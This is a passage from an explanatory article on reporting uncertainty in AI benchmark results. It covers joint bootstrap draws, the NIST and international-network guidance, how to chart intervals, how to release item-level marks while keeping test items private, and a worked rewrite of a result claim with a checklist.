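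Evaluators can report how the errors in different models' scores are correlated by publishing a table of covariances, which for ten models has 45 entries besides the ten variances. Joint bootstrap draws are more flexible. In each round, the analyst resamples the documents once, recomputes every model's score from that resample, and saves the scores as one row. A reader can then fit a line to each row and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the slopes, or count how often one model ranks above another. This also works for time horizons, whose intervals are too lopsided for a covariance to describe well. If the analyst draws a new resample for each model, the saved rows still reproduce each model's error bar but lose the correlations between models.

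For an index with a Bayesian fit, draws from the posterior distribution serve the same purpose. Either kind of draw covers only the uncertainty in the scores, so the reader still has to add the scatter of the models around the line.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST released AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks, as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guidance still seems to be a draft, since a document that an international network of government institutes completed in July links to the draft version. In November, NIST opened a separate draft for comment, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much an AI system improves what people can do.

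The AI 800-2 draft names two sources of variation for the statistical analysis, the randomness of a model's answers and the hypothetical sampling of test items. It warns that prompt format and task environment may add variation that the analysis doesn't count. It also suggests that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, reports these details and asks NIST to add each task's variance across runs. The researchers want this because a model that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails unpredictably. The variance would also show an auditor how much of the error bar comes from reruns.

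The other document is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. According to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and this is its first guidance of the kind. The guidance builds on the NIST draft and is for third-party evaluators. Its only sentence on uncertainty, in a list of common problems, recommends "appropriate uncertainty quantification, such as standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals".

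Both documents recommend that evaluators define what they are measuring, quantify the uncertainty and record the settings. The Network specifies that the records should include the model version, provider, code version, prompts, number of trials and method of aggregation. It tells evaluators to keep full logs but doesn't ask them to publish the logs, whereas the NIST draft encourages some publication.

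The Network's document leaves the most important choices open. It doesn't specify which estimand the interval should describe, what level the interval should have, or how to treat clustered items, and it doesn't mention covariances between models. The interpretation of results is outside its scope. Model B's ±0.4 and ±5.1 would both satisfy its sentence on uncertainty, unless the word "appropriate" rules one of them out.

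It recommends that evaluators who adjust prompts or settings do so on separate items, typically 70% to 80% of the total, and report results only on the rest. This prevents a biased score but widens the error bar. On a benchmark of 500 independent items, it could leave 125, which would double the standard error. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb. A report should give the number of items in the final set, not in the whole benchmark.

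Canada's innovation department, ISED, goes further in its post for a series by network members. *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that almost all evaluations report a confidence interval for performance on similar questions. Its example is a score of 83 out of 100 with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. The post doesn't name a method, but the numbers match the Wilson interval. The usual normal approximation would give 76% to 90%.

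This interval is for the model's true average. ISED describes it as the range of scores to expect on a different set of similar questions, but that range is wider, since a score on 100 new questions could easily fall anywhere from 73% to 93%. Even careful guidance can leave readers unsure what an interval means, so the meaning is worth stating in every report.

### How to draw the interval

Arawjo argues in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that charts should show labelled 95% intervals, because people read bars of one standard error as nearly certain. He also doubts that error bars are the best way to show an interval at all, citing experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014) that found two problems with error bars on bar charts:

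- Viewers think values inside the coloured bar are likelier than values outside it. For model B, 72% would look more plausible than 76%, although both are 2 points from the score.
- Viewers treat the end of the error bar as a cliff, with values either possible or impossible, and overestimate the size of differences.

Viewers drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots, in which the 95% interval is solid and the colour fades beyond it. Violin plots, which widen where values are more likely, worked equally well. Correll and Gleicher based the fading on a t distribution, which suits large samples and roughly normal data. Arawjo proposes a version that works with any method of computing intervals. Its colour is solid across the 95% interval, then falls to 20% opacity at the ends of the 99% interval and 2% at the ends of the 99.9% interval.

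The experiments support shading in general, but the outer edge of Arawjo's version, a 99.9% interval, is hard to estimate. With 1,000 bootstrap resamples, on average only half a resample falls beyond each end of that interval, so the position of each end depends mostly on chance. Estimating the ends requires at least 10,000 resamples, and preferably many more. Shading also doesn't account for any source of variation that the interval leaves out.

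Arawjo concedes that comparisons are too conservative if readers wait for 95% intervals to stop overlapping, a problem he links to Belia and colleagues (2005). He suggests that starting the fade at the 90% interval might help. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, 83% intervals just touch when p = 0.05. If the models answered the same items and their results have a correlation of 0.6, the right level is about 62%. No single level works for every pair, so a chart meant to compare two models should plot the paired difference with its own interval.

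Arawjo also wants developers to report the standard error, but not as the error bar. Readers need it to compute the uncertainty of a difference, weight scores in a fit or calculate chi-squared. They can recover it from a symmetric 95% interval by dividing the width by 3.92, but this fails on small benchmarks. For 19 correct answers out of 20, dividing the Wilson interval's width by 3.92 gives a standard error of 5.8 points, while the usual formula gives 4.9. The simplest solution is to draw the 95% interval and print the standard error in a table.

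### When the test items are private

Auditors can check sampling error using each item's score and group, without seeing the question. Evaluators can therefore publish these item-level results even when they have reason to withhold the questions. Publishing questions can ruin a benchmark, because developers may train on them, and questions about weapons or cyberattacks may be dangerous in themselves.

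| What the evaluators release | What an outsider can recompute | What the outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Marks under random item and group identifiers | Clustered errors, variance between runs, paired differences, trends | Whether the marks and the groups are right |
| Scores and covariances between models | The standard error of any difference or straight-line slope | The above, plus exclusions and the covariances themselves |
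| Joint bootstrap draws | The above, plus ranks and lopsided intervals | The same, plus the resampling |
| Full access for an independent auditor | Nothing directly | The auditor |

Random identifiers are the best choice for most benchmarks. Each item must keep the same identifier across models so that others can pair the results. The file shouldn't list the items in the order in which the models received them, because a developer who can match marks to questions could work out the answers. On a test with four options, three submissions, one answering A throughout, one B and one C, would reveal the whole answer key. Evaluators can reduce this risk further by limiting submissions and publishing marks only for released models.

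Readers can't tell from the marks alone what the items are like. For sensitive datasets, ISED recommends describing how the evaluators built and validated the items, and providing metadata and possibly synthetic examples. It also suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. An auditor would count as a trusted body.

NIST is building some of the infrastructure for such access. In July 2026 it launched a programme that tests models on blind datasets in a closed environment, starting with vision-language models in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NIST's AI centre also began working with the non-profit OpenMined in March on evaluation methods that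 keep data confidential. An auditor could recompute a standard error under the same kind of arrangement, though neither project is meant for auditing error bars.

Evaluators can also publish some items and keep the rest private. ISED proposes this as a check for contamination, since a model trained on the public items should do better on them than on the private ones. The difference between the two scores has an error bar too. If 500 independent items are split in half and the model scores about 74%, a gap of less than 8 points between the halves could easily be due to chance.

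### One sentence rewritten

Suppose a developer writes this about the invented evaluation:

> Model B scores 74% (±0.8), significantly ahead of model A at 70% (±0.9).

The intervals cover only reruns of the same items. On that basis the gap has a z of 6.4, but for new items of the same kind it is 1.9. A sound version would be:

> On new items like the 500 in this benchmark, we estimate that model B would score 74% (SE 2.6, 95% CI 69% to 79%) and model A 70% (SE 2.7, 95% CI 65% to 75%). The paired difference of 4.0 points (SE 2.1, 95% CI −0.1 to 8.1) does not establish which model is better. We computed the intervals from 10,000 joint bootstrap resamples of the 100 source documents. We used five runs per item, counted timeouts as failures, and kept the same prompt, harness and judge throughout.

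Before publishing, evaluators can check that the report:

- names the estimand and makes no claim beyond it
- counts items, groups and runs separately
- gives the standard error, and the interval's level and method
- lists what the analyst resampled and what stayed fixed
- explains every exclusion and when the evaluators decided on it
- gives an interval for each difference it claims
- links to item-level marks, or explains what replaces them
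- includes covariances or joint draws if the scores feed a ranking, index or trend
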